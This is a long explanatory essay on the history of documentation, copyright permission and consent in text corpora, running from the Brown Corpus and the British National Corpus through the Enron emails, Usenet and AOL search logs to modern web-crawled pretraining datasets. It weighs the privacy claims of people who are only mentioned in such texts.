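# Documentation and Consent for Personal Information in Language-Model Training Data, from Hand-Built Corpora to Web Crawls

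## What documentation, permission and consent mean for a text dataset

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by processing a very large amount of it. That text comes from a corpus, a collection of texts or transcripts stored on computer for studying language or training models. Anyone who builds a corpus must decide what to record about its sources (documentation), whether to ask the copyright owners before copying (permission), and whether to ask the people whose words or lives the texts contain (consent). The linguists who made the first general corpora wrote to copyright holders for permission, and some also had volunteers sign consent forms. Since about 2018, the makers of pretraining corpora, the much larger collections on which language models begin their training, have mostly taken text from the web without asking for permission or consent.

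Suppose that somebody posts this on a neighbourhood forum: "Marian Holt at number 12 has started chemotherapy again, so a few of us are taking turns with her dog." Some months later, a program that follows links and copies web pages reaches the forum and copies the post. This automated copying is called a web crawl, though legal texts tend to call it scraping. The post goes into one of the main crawl archives, which belongs to the nonprofit Common Crawl, and from there into a pretraining corpus. Common Crawl's data go back to 2008, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026). The company that runs the forum, the person who wrote the post and Marian Holt could each object, for different reasons.

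### Three claims on one sentence

The company that runs the site would object to the copying, since it sets the terms on which people may use its pages. Some sites have changed those terms because of AI. GenLaw, an online guide to generative AI and the law, mentions Reddit, which did so partly in response to developers who were scraping it. But the company may not own the words. The rights holder, meaning whoever owns the copyright, is often the publisher in print, but on a forum it is more commonly the person who wrote the post, and the company has only a licence to display it. Permission is the rights holder's agreement that others may copy and use a text, so a dataset builder who wants it must first find out whether to ask the company or the writer.

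Posting a text where anyone can read it does not give up its copyright. GenLaw distinguishes the public domain, which includes judicial opinions and works whose copyright has expired, from text that is merely available to the public. For instance, anyone can read the fan fiction on the website Archive of Our Own, but its authors keep their copyright. A single sentence about a dog is probably too short and plain for copyright to protect, but a long post, or several years of posts, is more likely to be protected.

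The writer has a second claim, to autonomy, which does not depend on copyright. Autonomy here means being able to decide whether and for what purpose one's words are used. Someone who wrote a post to organise dog-walking may not want it used to train a commercial product, or may object only to the company involved. People exercise this autonomy through consent, which is informed agreement to a particular use. A person whose conversation a linguist records may own no copyright in the recording but still have good reason to expect to be asked for consent.

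Marian Holt did not write the post and may never have visited the forum. Her claim concerns the information in it, and copyright doesn't help her because it protects wording, not facts. A paraphrase could satisfy any rights holder and, unless it dropped her name, still tell a stranger just as much about her chemotherapy. Developers now paraphrase web text on a very large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the firm DatologyAI produced more than 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text for model training, about 6.5 trillion of them by having models rephrase web material.

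*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie. If a dataset builder removes every message Alice wrote, Bob's reply still reveals the divorce. Removing the whole exchange between Alice and Bob still leaves Bob's message to Charlie. So a right over one's own words, even when strictly respected, is not a right over information about oneself. The paper also describes a real case from the Enron emails, which the US government released after investigating the energy company for fraud and which researchers then turned into a corpus. An employee had emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance, so her number is in the corpus even though she did not work for Enron.

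Their account of what goes wrong in such cases draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as information flowing in the way people expect in a given setting. Five features define a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A change in any one of them can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. The information about Marian Holt is the same before and after training, but its recipients change from forum readers who might walk the dog to potentially all the users of a model, if the model retains the sentence and reproduces it.

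"Publicly accessible does not mean public-intended", Brown and colleagues write, and they conclude that developers should train only on text that was explicitly meant for public use. This rule protects the writer of the post better than it protects Marian Holt, whom the post describes, because the writer can choose to publish what she would have shared only with people on her street. Doxing, the publication of someone's private details in order to expose them, is one of their own examples, and the doxer usually wants as large an audience as possible. The rule protects her only if her intention counts as well as the writer's, and then somebody has to find out what she intended.

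### Agreeing beforehand and objecting afterwards

An opt-in rule keeps material out of a dataset until someone agrees to its use, while an opt-out rule includes it until someone objects. The two rules would give the same result if everybody knew about the dataset and had a view. Hardly anybody does, so the choice of rule largely decides what happens to the material of people who say nothing.

Opt-in is the more protective of the two, but Brown and colleagues doubt that it would produce informed consent. They imagine a chat service that asks users whether it may train on their messages, perhaps letting them flag messages one at a time. Their first concern is that users would be agreeing to an unknown risk, because even specialists only partly understand how much a model retains and how well the defences work. Research may in time reduce that concern. Their second concern would remain, because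 sensitive information is usually held by several people, and one person's agreement would mean little unless they all agreed together.

Joint consent is too strict as a general rule. Biographers and journalists write about people without their consent, and few readers think this is always wrong. The argument for joint consent does show that one person can't consent for everyone in a text by clicking a button, but it doesn't settle which information about other people is serious enough to need their agreement.

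Personal information is, in general terms, information that identifies a living person or relates to an identifiable one, but the legal definition varies from country to country. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) compared official definitions and found them vague and often in conflict. American documents use the term "personally identifying information", European and Brazilian law uses "personal data", and Chinese, Australian and South African law uses "personal information". The paper proposed sorting the information by type and then by risk. Information is low-risk if it fits a large group of people, and medium-risk if it fits a small group and reveals nothing sensitive. It is high-risk if it either singles out one person or reveals something sensitive about a small group. The risk is extreme if the information singles out one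 person and also reveals something sensitive about them, as the forum post does with a name, a house number and an illness.

Using the post without consent may still be legal. European law, for example, recognises other grounds for using personal data, and regulators have debated at length whether training falls under them.

### What a dataset's records can hold

Documentation can state where each text came from, who wrote it and when, who gave permission, and what the dataset is known to contain. The documentation for the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose from 1961, covers nearly all of this. *Brown Corpus Manual* (Francis and Kucera, 1964) lists the corpus's 500 samples individually, with the copyright permission for each, and notes the misprints found in the originals.

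For web text, some of those entries are very hard to fill in. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) retrospectively describes C4, a pretraining corpus that Google researchers made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. It recommends documentation at three levels: the metadata (such as which websites the text came from), the text itself, and whatever the makers' filters removed. Dodge, Sap and colleagues could count the websites, and the largest single source was, unexpectedly, Google's patent site. But the pages often didn't say who wrote the text or when. In place of the date of writing, they used the date on which the Internet Archive first indexed the address, though it had indexed only about 65% of the addresses in C4.

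Later corpora have the same trouble with dates. *DHPLT* (2026), a set of corpora for studying how word meanings change, had to date each page by when a crawler downloaded it, but a crawler can download in 2020 a page written in 2001. Such a time stamp on the forum post would not show whether Marian Holt was ill last month or fifteen years ago.

Consent depends on these records, since people cannot refuse or withdraw from a dataset if they cannot find out that they are in it. To have the post removed, Marian Holt would need to know that the dataset exists, that it includes pages from the forum, that this post is among them, and whom to write to. For many models, she could learn only that the dataset exists. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens from public online sources, and the Chinese developer of Qwen 2.5 reported up to 18 trillion, but *Facts Fade Fast*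 (2025) points out that neither specified exactly which sources. Both companies let anyone download the finished models, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) do not mean open data. Few projects also publish their training data.

Dodge and colleagues served her better by putting a searchable index of C4 online, though they committed to keeping it up only until the end of 2021. She could have searched for her own name, but only if she had thought that a corpus for training language models might contain it.

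Someone who finds one copy of their text in a dataset may not have found every copy. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that combines 57 Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2025 with Internet Archive crawls from 2012 to 2020. The team removed near-duplicates across the whole collection for most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, to save computation. An English forum post that stayed online for several years can therefore appear more than once, and deleting it from the forum does not remove the older copies.

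A rights holder needs little more than a list of sources and licences, and a writer also needs to know the purpose. Marian Holt needs an index of the people the texts mention. That is the most awkward record to make, because an index that listed names beside illnesses would be a worse breach of privacy than the scattered posts. Subramani and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when checking the personal information that their software had detected in C4. They reviewed samples themselves because they decided that hiring crowdworkers would spread the information further.

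### From a million words to thirty trillion tokens

According to GenLaw, modern training sets contain too many items for their builders to know the content, source and context of each one. The exact growth in size is hard to state because the unit of counting has changed. Francis and Kucera counted words, treating any string of characters with a space on either side as a word. Developers now count tokens, and the total depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. C4 has about 156 billion tokens under one tokenizer and 173 billion under another.

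ukWaC, for which the WaCky project crawled British websites in the 2000s, falls between the hand-built corpora and C4 in size. HPLT 3.0 is at the top of the range, and Oepen and colleagues call it "likely the largest generally available multilingual collection" of its kind. It may not be the largest overall, because *UltraX* (2026), a paper on cleaning training text, gives about the same size for the older RedPajama-v2. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is somewhat smaller. Companies report similar totals for training their own models, as in the model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026). The table's count for the British National Corpus comes from the corpus's own *The BNC in numbers*; an older count, in Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *The British National Corpus*, is slightly over 100 million.

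| Corpus or training set | Released | Size | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | 1964 | 1,014,312 words | Francis and Kucera |
| British National Corpus | 1990s | 96,986,707 words | British National Corpus |
| ukWaC | 2000s | 1.9 billion tokens, or 2 billion words in round figures | WaCky (round figure) |
| C4 | 2019 | 156 billion or 173 billion tokens | Dodge and colleagues; Subramani and colleagues |
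| RedPajama-v2 | 2023 | about 30 trillion tokens | *UltraX* |
| Essential-Web v1.0 | 2025 | 24 trillion tokens | *Essential-Web v1.0* |
| HPLT 3.0 | 2025 | 30 trillion tokens | Oepen and colleagues |
| Trinity Large training mix | 2026 | 20 trillion tokens | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning training data | 2026 | over 20 trillion tokens | NVIDIA |

The first general corpus, the Brown Corpus, held a million words, in samples averaging 2,028.6 words each. People sometimes say that datasets grew from thousands of words to trillions, but the lower figure is right only for small specialist datasets or a single Brown sample.

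One way to picture the size of these datasets, taken from the British National Corpus's page, is to imagine reading them aloud at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day of the year. At that pace, the Brown Corpus would take two weeks, the British National Corpus a little under four years, and C4 about 6,000 years. HPLT 3.0 would take around a million years if its tokens are counted as words.

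For permission and consent, the number of separate texts matters more than the number of words. Francis and Kucera had to get permission for 500 samples. C4 has 365 million documents, each from its own web address, and HPLT 3.0 has about 29 billion. The number of people to ask grows faster for some claims than for others. One agreement with the company that runs a forum might cover the copying of every page on it, while asking the writers would mean contacting each account holder. Neither approach would involve asking Marian Holt, who has no account.

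## Permission letters and signed consent forms, 1961 to 2005

Most of the texts in the Brown Corpus were in copyright, so Francis and Kucera, two linguists at Brown University, needed permission to copy them. They had chosen the texts largely at random, mainly from two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island, and found some of the magazines in a second-hand shop in New York. Every copyright holder whose text they used gave permission without charging a fee, on the understanding that the corpus would serve mainly scholarly research in linguistics, stylistics and related subjects.

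Francis and Kucera turned that understanding into conditions for anyone who wanted the tapes. An institution could not make copies for use elsewhere without written permission from Brown's linguistics department. Its researchers could print out the text for non-profit work and quote short extracts, but to reproduce more they had to write to the sample's copyright holder, identified in the manual's copyright statements. Commercial publishers needed the department's permission to make public use of the corpus, and the department could also refer them to the individual copyright holders.

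A British counterpart, the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus, took eight years to build and closely matched the American one, with 500 texts printed in 1961. Johansson, Leech and Goodluck (1978), in *Manual of Information to Accompany the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus of British English*, thank the copyright holders for contributing their texts free of charge. The terms were stricter for companies, which needed permission from every copyright holder whose text they wanted to use, not just from one university department. For the whole corpus, that could mean hundreds of letters. Everyone who ordered a copy, academic or not, first signed a contract.

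These conditions were workable because there were few users. By 1979, fifteen years after the Brown Corpus first appeared, Francis and Kucera knew of just over 160 copies.

### Letters to the publishers

The British National Corpus was to be a hundred times larger. Work began in January 1991 under a consortium of three dictionary publishers (Oxford University Press, Longman and Chambers), the British Library, and the universities of Oxford and Lancaster, with a substantial government grant. The consortium later published its standard letters in *Permissions Requests* so that other corpus builders could reuse them.

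The project sent its first letter to a publisher's permissions department, explaining what a corpus was and enclosing a leaflet about the project. It asked the publisher to opt in by signing a copy of the request and returning it. If the publisher did not control the rights, the project asked who did.

A second letter, in a version dated 21 May 1991, set out the terms. The project wanted free, non-exclusive use of the text throughout the world for as long as its copyright lasted. A publisher with narrower rights could tick boxes to grant whatever rights it had. The project would store at most 40,000 words of any title. If a text was shorter than that, the project would delete a tenth and store the rest. These limits were meant to ensure that the corpus never held a complete copy of any text, and so could not replace the book.

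An accompanying sheet of questions and answers gave three reasons for offering no fee. The project was not for profit, no single text would make up more than 0.04% of the corpus, and each sample was there only as an example of language in use. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because any text is a tiny fraction of a large enough collection, and the builder of a very large corpus could use the same argument to justify paying nobody.

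The sheet also listed uses for the texts, including dictionaries, word-frequency statistics and machine translation software, and promised that no sample would go into any product in its original form. The British National Corpus's *Design of the corpus* summarises an internal planning paper from April 1991 that listed artificial intelligence among the likely applications. The people who built the corpus therefore expected companies to develop language software with it and told publishers so in general terms, but in 1991 they could not have told them about chatbots able to recite passages from their training text.

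Publishers could also see what users had to sign. The British National Corpus's *BNC User Licence* allows a user to work on the corpus for linguistic research or to develop language products, but not to pass it to anyone outside the research group or publish more than copyright law's fair-dealing rules allow. The user must keep a written record of every copy and its location, and hand it over on request. When the licence ends, the user must erase all copies and have an authorised officer confirm this in writing. The project promised to keep a register of recipients that publishers could inspect. In principle, a publisher could find out who held its text, and the consortium could then ask the holder where each copy was.

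Each written text has its own record, much like those for the Brown Corpus. Burnard (2000) gives the publisher, date and approximate length of each text in *List of works excerpted*. For example, the entry for a set of leaflets from the charity Aids Care Education & Training gives the year 1991 and a length of about 8,115 words.

The consortium, three of whose members were publishers, attributed its success partly to good contacts in British publishing and to its standing as a nationally funded project. It had also consulted the Publishers' Association, the Society of Authors, the Writers' Guild and the Association of Authors' Agents, all of which supported the request. For many writers, this consultation was probably the closest anyone came to asking them. The letters went to permissions departments, and an author who had signed over the relevant rights might never have heard about the corpus.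 The publisher's permission settled the copyright claim, but it left a professional body to represent the writer's own claim, even though the writer might not belong to that body.

### Volunteers with personal stereos

About a tenth of the British National Corpus is transcribed speech. Some of it comes from lectures, sermons, union meetings, radio phone-ins and similar events. The remaining 4.2 million words are everyday conversation that volunteers recorded.

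The British Market Research Bureau recruited the volunteers for Longman. In its letter, the Bureau asked each volunteer to carry a personal stereo for two to seven days, record every conversation except telephone calls, and note the details in a yellow booklet. An interviewer would return to collect the tapes and bring a £25 gift voucher, partly as thanks and partly "in consideration of the rights you have granted". The Bureau also promised complete anonymity, writing that "no-one will know who has used the words".

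The volunteers then signed a form consenting to the use of the recordings for scientific study and for publication by language researchers and by writers of dictionaries and teaching materials. They also agreed that all rights in the recorded conversations would belong to the British National Corpus. This is a far better record of consent than any that exists for a web page, because the form named the purpose and the kinds of user, and volunteers could phone either of two named people with questions about the recording.

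*The Spoken BNC2014* (Love, Dembry and colleagues, 2017) reports that 124 adult volunteers recorded more than 1,000 people, so roughly seven in eight of the speakers were friends, relatives, colleagues and shopkeepers who had not received the letter.

Thompson (2004) writes in *Spoken language corpora* that the volunteers had to record the other speakers' consent on forms supplied by the project. Coleman (2012), whose Oxford laboratory later worked on the tapes, writes in *Linked Speech in Crowd/Cloud Corpus Consortia* that the volunteers obtained permission after each conversation. According to the British National Corpus user guide, in many cases only the person carrying the recorder knew that it was running, because the team wanted speech as close as possible to natural conversation. The three accounts are compatible: the volunteer recorded people without telling them and then asked whether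 they minded. The standard letter, however, does not explain this. For *Spoken corpora*, Smart (2005) asked several people in charge of such collections about permission and noticed that the letter did not seem to cover the other speakers. The instruction to ask for their consent may have been in the separate recording guidelines that the consent form mentions.

Asking for consent after recording lets people know exactly what they have said before they agree to its use. But the recording already exists, and the person asking is a friend or spouse who has promised to hand in the tapes, so refusing is harder than it would be with a stranger. What the other speakers knew about the corpus also depended on how well the volunteer explained it.

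In *Ethics and respondents*, McEnery and Hardie (2012) call the recruits who carry the recorders "respondents" and everyone whose voice is on the tape "participants". They argue that all participants needed to give informed consent, and that the researchers placed an ethical duty on people who were not researchers by leaving respondents to collect it. They conclude that researchers must supervise the method more closely and leave out any recording if they doubt that the respondent followed the procedure, but not that the method itself is wrong.

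Telephone corpora could avoid the difficulty. The speakers in Switchboard, a collection of American calls from the early 1990s, enrolled in advance, so both people on each call had agreed to take part. An automatic operator connected them in pairs and gave them a topic. The conversations were less natural as a result, because strangers were talking about a set subject.

The successor to the British National Corpus's conversations suggests that secrecy had not been essential in face-to-face recording either. Between 2012 and 2016, volunteers used their own phones to record 668 speakers, and Love and colleagues required every speaker to give informed consent beforehand. Volunteers earned £18 for each hour of usable recording, paid only once all the consent forms were complete. The corpus reached 11.5 million words, more than twice as much conversation as in the original, although knowing about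 the recorder may have changed how some people talked.

### People who signed nothing

Subramani and colleagues contrast web corpora with earlier ones, which in their view had adequate anonymisation and consent. The letters and forms support this claim for copyright holders and, with reservations, for the people who carried the recorders, but it is largely untrue for people whom the texts only mention.

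Neither the Brown Corpus nor its British counterpart was designed to hide anyone's identity. Francis and Kucera altered nothing in their texts, not even obvious misprints, so the names stayed in. Forty-four of their samples are news reports, including society news, and another 75 come from a category that includes biography and memoirs. The grammatically tagged version gives people's names the same tag as other proper nouns, which makes them easier to extract. Permission from a newspaper or publisher covered copying these texts but was not consent from the people described in them.

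This practice is defensible because the texts were already in print, usually after an editor had read them, and anyone could find them in a library. Copying 2,000 words of a published biography onto a tape for linguists hardly changes who is likely to read about its subject. The Brown Corpus therefore did little harm by the standard of Nissenbaum's contextual integrity.

The defence does not extend to private conversation. In the late 1990s, the linguist Geoffrey Sampson and his team labelled by hand the grammatical structure of 40 extracts from conversations in the British National Corpus (BNC) for the *CHRISTINE Corpus* (Sampson, 2000). The BNC's user guide, as quoted by Atwell (2014), guaranteed "complete anonymity" and said the compilers had removed all full names and addresses. Sampson found that they had removed the speakers' surnames and a few other proper names but left their forenames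 and the date and place of each recording, and that some of the places were small villages.

A stranger would struggle to identify anyone from those details, but a neighbour might be able to, particularly if the forename was unusual. Sampson thought anonymity towards acquaintances mattered at least as much as anonymity towards outsiders, because teenagers chatting freely have more to fear from a teacher or a parent than from a linguist. Some of the speakers had also understood that they would be anonymous. In one extract, a girl tells her friend that the researchers don't use names and "just say ... sixteen-year-old girl".

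The same two girls refer to a schoolmate by her forename and say that she behaves like a whore. The schoolmate is in the same position as Marian Holt. Sampson argued that she deserved anonymity as much as the speakers did, and arguably more, because she had signed no release form. He also found a text containing a series of damaging remarks about the management of a named secondary school, and another in which the speakers criticise the sexual morals of a named American actress.

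For his own corpus, Sampson replaced every speaker's forename with one of the same rhythm and, where he could, the same associations of age, class and region. He also removed or changed the names of third parties and institutions where the remarks might embarrass them. Very little of linguistic interest was lost, but he admitted that anyone could undo the work by comparing his files with the originals, which were already in circulation. Once a corpus has been distributed with names in it, changing them in a later version protects people only from accidental discovery.

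Sampson gave examples rather than a count, so his evidence shows that the anonymisation failed in some places but not how often. He was later fairly sure, in *Ethical review of spoken corpus collection* (Sampson, 2011), that some of the material broke the European data protection directive, though possibly not the weaker British law that implemented it. In *Anonymity in BNC* (Sampson, 2014), he called the anonymisation so inadequate that it was "really a joke".

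Martin Wynne, who worked on language resources at Oxford, replied in *anonymity in BNC* (2014). He agreed that people mentioned in the conversations had imperfect protection, but said he knew of no problem, legal or otherwise, in more than twenty years that came from anyone being identified. That is some reassurance about harm, but much weaker evidence that people were content, because the schoolmate could complain only if she knew about the corpus and found the extract. Wynne also presumed that the risk would diminish with time, which is plausible for the transcripts because the girls and their schoolmate are now middle-aged.

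This is less clear for the recordings. In 2009 and 2010, Coleman and his colleagues worked with the British Library to digitise about 1,400 hours of the tapes, and by 2012 they had put most of them online. They anonymised the sound according to the original rules for the transcripts, which Sampson had found inadequate. The recruitment letter had promised that nobody would know whose voices were on the tapes, but a friend can recognise a voice without hearing a name. However, the University of Oxford tells users that the terms on which the contributors gave permission still govern the recordings.

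McEnery and Hardie reached much the same view as Sampson about people whom speakers discuss. They argued that compilers should change all the names because getting informed consent from the people discussed is difficult or impossible. They gave the example of a recorded accusation of a crime, which might lead the police to investigate someone who had never met the person making the recording.

The limit on who could obtain a copy was therefore the main protection for the people mentioned in these corpora. Publishers had wanted it to protect their copyrights. The schoolmate benefited by accident, and she would lose that protection if somebody released the text more freely.

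### Advice to corpus builders in 2005

Much of this practice had become standard advice by the time Wynne edited *Developing Linguistic Corpora*, a handbook for people starting their own corpora. The contributors completed their chapters in 2004, and the book appeared in print in 2005.

In the chapter on records, *Metadata for corpus work*, Lou Burnard (2004), who also edited the British National Corpus's list of sources, argues that metadata restores the context linguists remove when they extract examples. Without it, the researcher has only "disconnected words of unknowable provenance or authenticity". Burnard considers a description of every source essential. For published works, it should be detailed enough for someone to find an independent copy and check the corpus against it. Burnard says builders should also record how they chose and cut the samples, what they corrected or left out,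 and any licence that applies. For speech, they should note the time and place, the social setting and the characteristics of the speakers, because these details are hard to collect later.

This last recommendation conflicts with anonymity. A date, village, age and occupation are valuable to a linguist studying dialect, but together they may identify one person. Sampson had faced the same conflict and decided that the dates and places were scientific data he must keep, so he changed the names instead.

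Thompson's advice on consent was stricter than the practice of the early 1990s. He advised researchers to obtain informed consent, before gathering any data, from everyone who features clearly in the transcript or video, and to keep proof of it on paper or on the recording. He acknowledged that people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded. Sinclair (2004), in *How to build a corpus*, left more room for secret recording. He warned that many countries forbid it, and suggested that researchers elsewhere consider letting participants have the tape deleted afterwards and cutting any passage that could identify them. Both were concerned with the people taking part in the conversation, and neither discussed how to protect somebody like the schoolmate, although Sampson had described her case four years earlier.

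The guide was firmest about copyright. In *Archiving, distribution and preservation*, Wynne (2004) wrote that British law forbade copying published material, including text on the open web, without the rights holder's permission. Keeping a corpus private did not solve the problem, because the copying itself could break the law. He advised builders to document every agreement with copyright holders, funders and anyone else involved. Yet he conceded that the legal position was rarely certain, and that in practice builders usually had to estimate the chance of being sued. A builder who relied on that estimate could go ahead without the reply for each text that the permission letters of 1991 had asked for.

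Sinclair noted that some authors refused to let a corpus include their work or insisted on high fees, and that typing in printed text was slow and expensive. Web pages were free to download and already digital. He recommended contacting the named copyright holder of a web page if there was doubt, which is reasonable advice for someone collecting a few hundred pages by hand. He also observed that a collection could grow quickly if its builder subscribed to suitable email lists, but did not mention asking the people who wrote the messages. By then, some builders of much larger web corpora were copying pages first and offering to remove them on request.

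## Reused records and the first web crawls, 1994 to 2015

Researchers obtained some private writing without writing to a publisher or having volunteers sign a form, because somebody else had already made it public. The best-known case is the Enron emails. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity and gas markets in the United States, collected them while investigating whether companies had manipulated energy prices in the western states. At least 200 companies and other bodies supplied more than two terabytes of records.

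On 5 March 2003, FERC gave notice that it intended to publish nearly all of this material, and allowed one week for objections. Eighteen companies and organisations replied. Enron, by then bankrupt, did not reply, and neither did any individual employee. Three of the companies that replied objected to the release of personal information about their staff.

FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003) rejected the objection. The commissioners accepted that they could legally withhold such information, but decided that the public needed to see the full record behind their rulings. Some employees had chatted about their private lives on recorded trading lines, which the order called "unfortunate, but not sufficient to override the public's need". The order also described removing the personal passages as "immensely time-consuming". Companies had three days, including a weekend,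 to send in redacted copies of documents containing details such as social security numbers, and only one did.

There is a strong public-interest argument for publishing emails about trading strategy, but only a weak one for publishing emails about somebody's marriage. FERC published both because it did not want to take the time to separate them.

### Removing emails after publication

FERC put the records online on 26 March. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013), they included more than 1.6 million emails from 2000 to 2002. Two days after the release, Enron filed the first of seven motions asking FERC to take down particular documents, and worried employees began calling the agency's hotline. Enron also went to a federal appeals court, which on 7 April ordered FERC to temporarily remove all the company's emails from the website.

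FERC took the emails down that day and invited requests for permanent removal, including from people outside Enron whose information was in the data. Its notice in the Federal Register (2003) set a deadline ten days away and warned that "generalized comments or concerns" would not count. Each request had to identify the documents precisely enough for staff to find them, which must have been hard for a private individual while the emails were offline.

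Companies and individuals nevertheless asked for the removal of 124,697 separate documents. FERC restored everything that nobody had asked it to remove, then spent most of a year reviewing the rest. FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) completed the review. Over three rounds, the staff permanently withheld 29,085 documents (5,128, 15,806 and 8,151) and cleared the other 95,612 for release. The documents withheld in the last round contained social security numbers, home telephone numbers, performance evaluations and personal photographs, and some were spam.

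Close to a quarter of the requests succeeded, which suggests that FERC had published a good deal it had no reason to publish. The review missed any material that nobody had reported. People who had only written to someone at Enron were especially unlikely to report anything, since they might not have known that their emails were online. Techdirt's *Personal Emails To And From Enron Employees Online For Everyone To See* (2003) mentions an email in which someone outside the company confessed to a youthful crush on an Enron employee. That email was still on the website that October.

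### From evidence to research corpus

Researchers turned the emails into a corpus because they had almost nothing else like them. Scientists at MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute SRI International were working on a software assistant for office workers and needed real email to test it. FERC's online format was unusable, so Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000. Others removed duplicates and attachments and repaired the folders.

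Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages from 158 users in the raw version. They wanted to study how people file their email, so they cut this to 200,399 by removing computer-generated folders and duplicates, not private details. The largest thread they found was 1,124 nearly identical messages to Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, demanding that he donate the proceeds of his share sales. Klimt and Yang took them for spam, but the subject line reads more like a petition. If it was one, the senders were probably members of the public who wanted Lay to read their message and had no idea it would end up in a research corpus.

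Most researchers used the version of the Enron emails from William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon, which has about half a million messages and no attachments. The Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015) notes that some messages are missing because affected employees asked for their removal. In *Enron Email Dataset* (2015), Cohen asked users to be sensitive to the privacy of the people involved, many of whom had nothing to do with the events under investigation. He also asked anyone who had the 2004, 2009 or 2011 version to replace it with the new one or make the same changes to their own copy. He could not require this, unlike the British National Corpus, which could demand written confirmation that a user had erased every copy.

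A separate copy of the emails, with attachments, circulated among lawyers who used it to practise searching electronic evidence. It became one of Amazon's public datasets in 2012. A year later, when the emails had been public for ten years, EDRM (2013), the standards organisation that distributed this copy, announced that consultants from the software company Nuix had found more than 10,000 items containing private information. These included 572 items with social security or other national identity numbers belonging to thousands of people, 60 with credit card numbers, and 532 about highly personal matters such as illness or legal trouble.

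These counts do not apply directly to Cohen's version, because many of the worst items were spreadsheets of staff details and his version has no attachments. But it still contains personal information in the text of messages, including the social security number of the employee's wife that Brown and colleagues described. When MIT Technology Review's reporter browsed the sent mail of Vincent Kaminski, a former Enron managing director, he easily found a home phone number, the name of Kaminski's wife and an unflattering opinion of a colleague. Kaminski was most disturbed that his emails about personnel complaints and job candidates had become public. One candidate he had interviewed was upset to find the assessment public.

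Styler (2011), in *The EnronSent Corpus*, removed the names of senders and recipients, which a linguist studying word patterns doesn't need, from 96,107 sent messages. Styler wrote that FERC had put all the messages in the public domain, but also asked users to keep the writers' privacy in mind. The public-domain claim is doubtful under copyright law, because a government agency can disclose a private letter without ending the writer's rights in its wording. GenLaw groups the Enron emails with datasets that were "either a matter of public record or explicitly licensed", which is accurate about their release but doesn't settle who owned them.

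The records website MuckRock found that the official source for the emails, the government contractor's page, had been down since at least August 2013. The contractor said FERC was reviewing the data. By then other people had copies, so the page's removal made little difference. The emails later became part of the Pile, a large pretraining corpus, and are still labeled as a Pile component in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

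### Newsgroup posts and search queries

Unlike the Enron emails, Usenet posts were written for the public. Usenet was a worldwide system of discussion groups, older than the web, where anyone could read and reply to posts. In January 2007, Cyrus Shaoul of the University of Alberta told other corpus researchers about his collection of posts in *8 billion word English USENET corpus available for download* (Shaoul, 2007). The collection covered October 2005 to December 2006 and was already about eighty times the size of the British National Corpus. He planned to add new posts every month. A university policy on network use limited downloads to people on academic networks, a restriction he said he wished he could lift.

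Shaoul's announcement does not mention asking the writers. It offers the corpus under a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that copyright owners use to let others reuse their work. He could license his own work in compiling the collection, but not the posts, which other people had written.

The University of Alberta's *A reduced redundancy USENET corpus (2005-2011)* describes the later version, which draws on 47,860 newsgroups. To protect the writers' privacy, the makers discarded the header of every post, which contains the sender's name and address. They also replaced "obvious" email addresses and web links in the text with placeholders. Removing paragraphs that appeared more than twice and passages quoted from other posts reduced the corpus from 30 billion words to 7 billion. This was meant to improve the quality of the data, but it also left fewer copies of any one person's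 words.

These measures protected the writer of a post much better than the people mentioned in it. If the post about Marian Holt had appeared in a newsgroup, removing the header would have removed her neighbour's name but left hers in the text. Discarding the headers also made it harder to honour a later objection, because the makers could not recover them and so could not find everything a particular person had posted.

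From the mid-1990s, Usenet writers could ask archives not to keep a post by adding the line "X-No-Archive: yes" to it. The line normally went in the header, and the corpus's documentation does not record whether the makers checked for it before discarding the headers.

In August 2006, the internet company AOL released a more intimate kind of text, about twenty million search queries that some 657,000 customers had typed over three months. Its research division replaced each customer's name with a number and put the queries online to help academics, who had few realistic records of how people search. Princeton CITP's *Great, Now They'll Never Give Us Data* explains that companies kept most such data to themselves and that researchers relied on a few old datasets.

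The numbers failed to hide customers' identities because all of one customer's queries carried the same number. Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the New York Times had identified customer 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for several people with her surname, and the reporters compared these searches with telephone listings. Her other queries included "dog that urinates on everything", according to CNN Money's *AOL, Part 2*. The reporters named her with her permission.

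She had also looked up symptoms such as hand tremors. She told the reporters that she often researched illnesses for worried friends, so a stranger reading the log would have attributed her friends' health problems to her. AOL's customers had not published their searches, and the company released them without asking the customers' permission or, evidently, consulting its own lawyers. A spokesman told CNN Money that the release was "a screw up" and that nobody had vetted it properly (*AOL gives away users web searches*, 2006). AOL deleted the file after about three days, but other sites had copied it.

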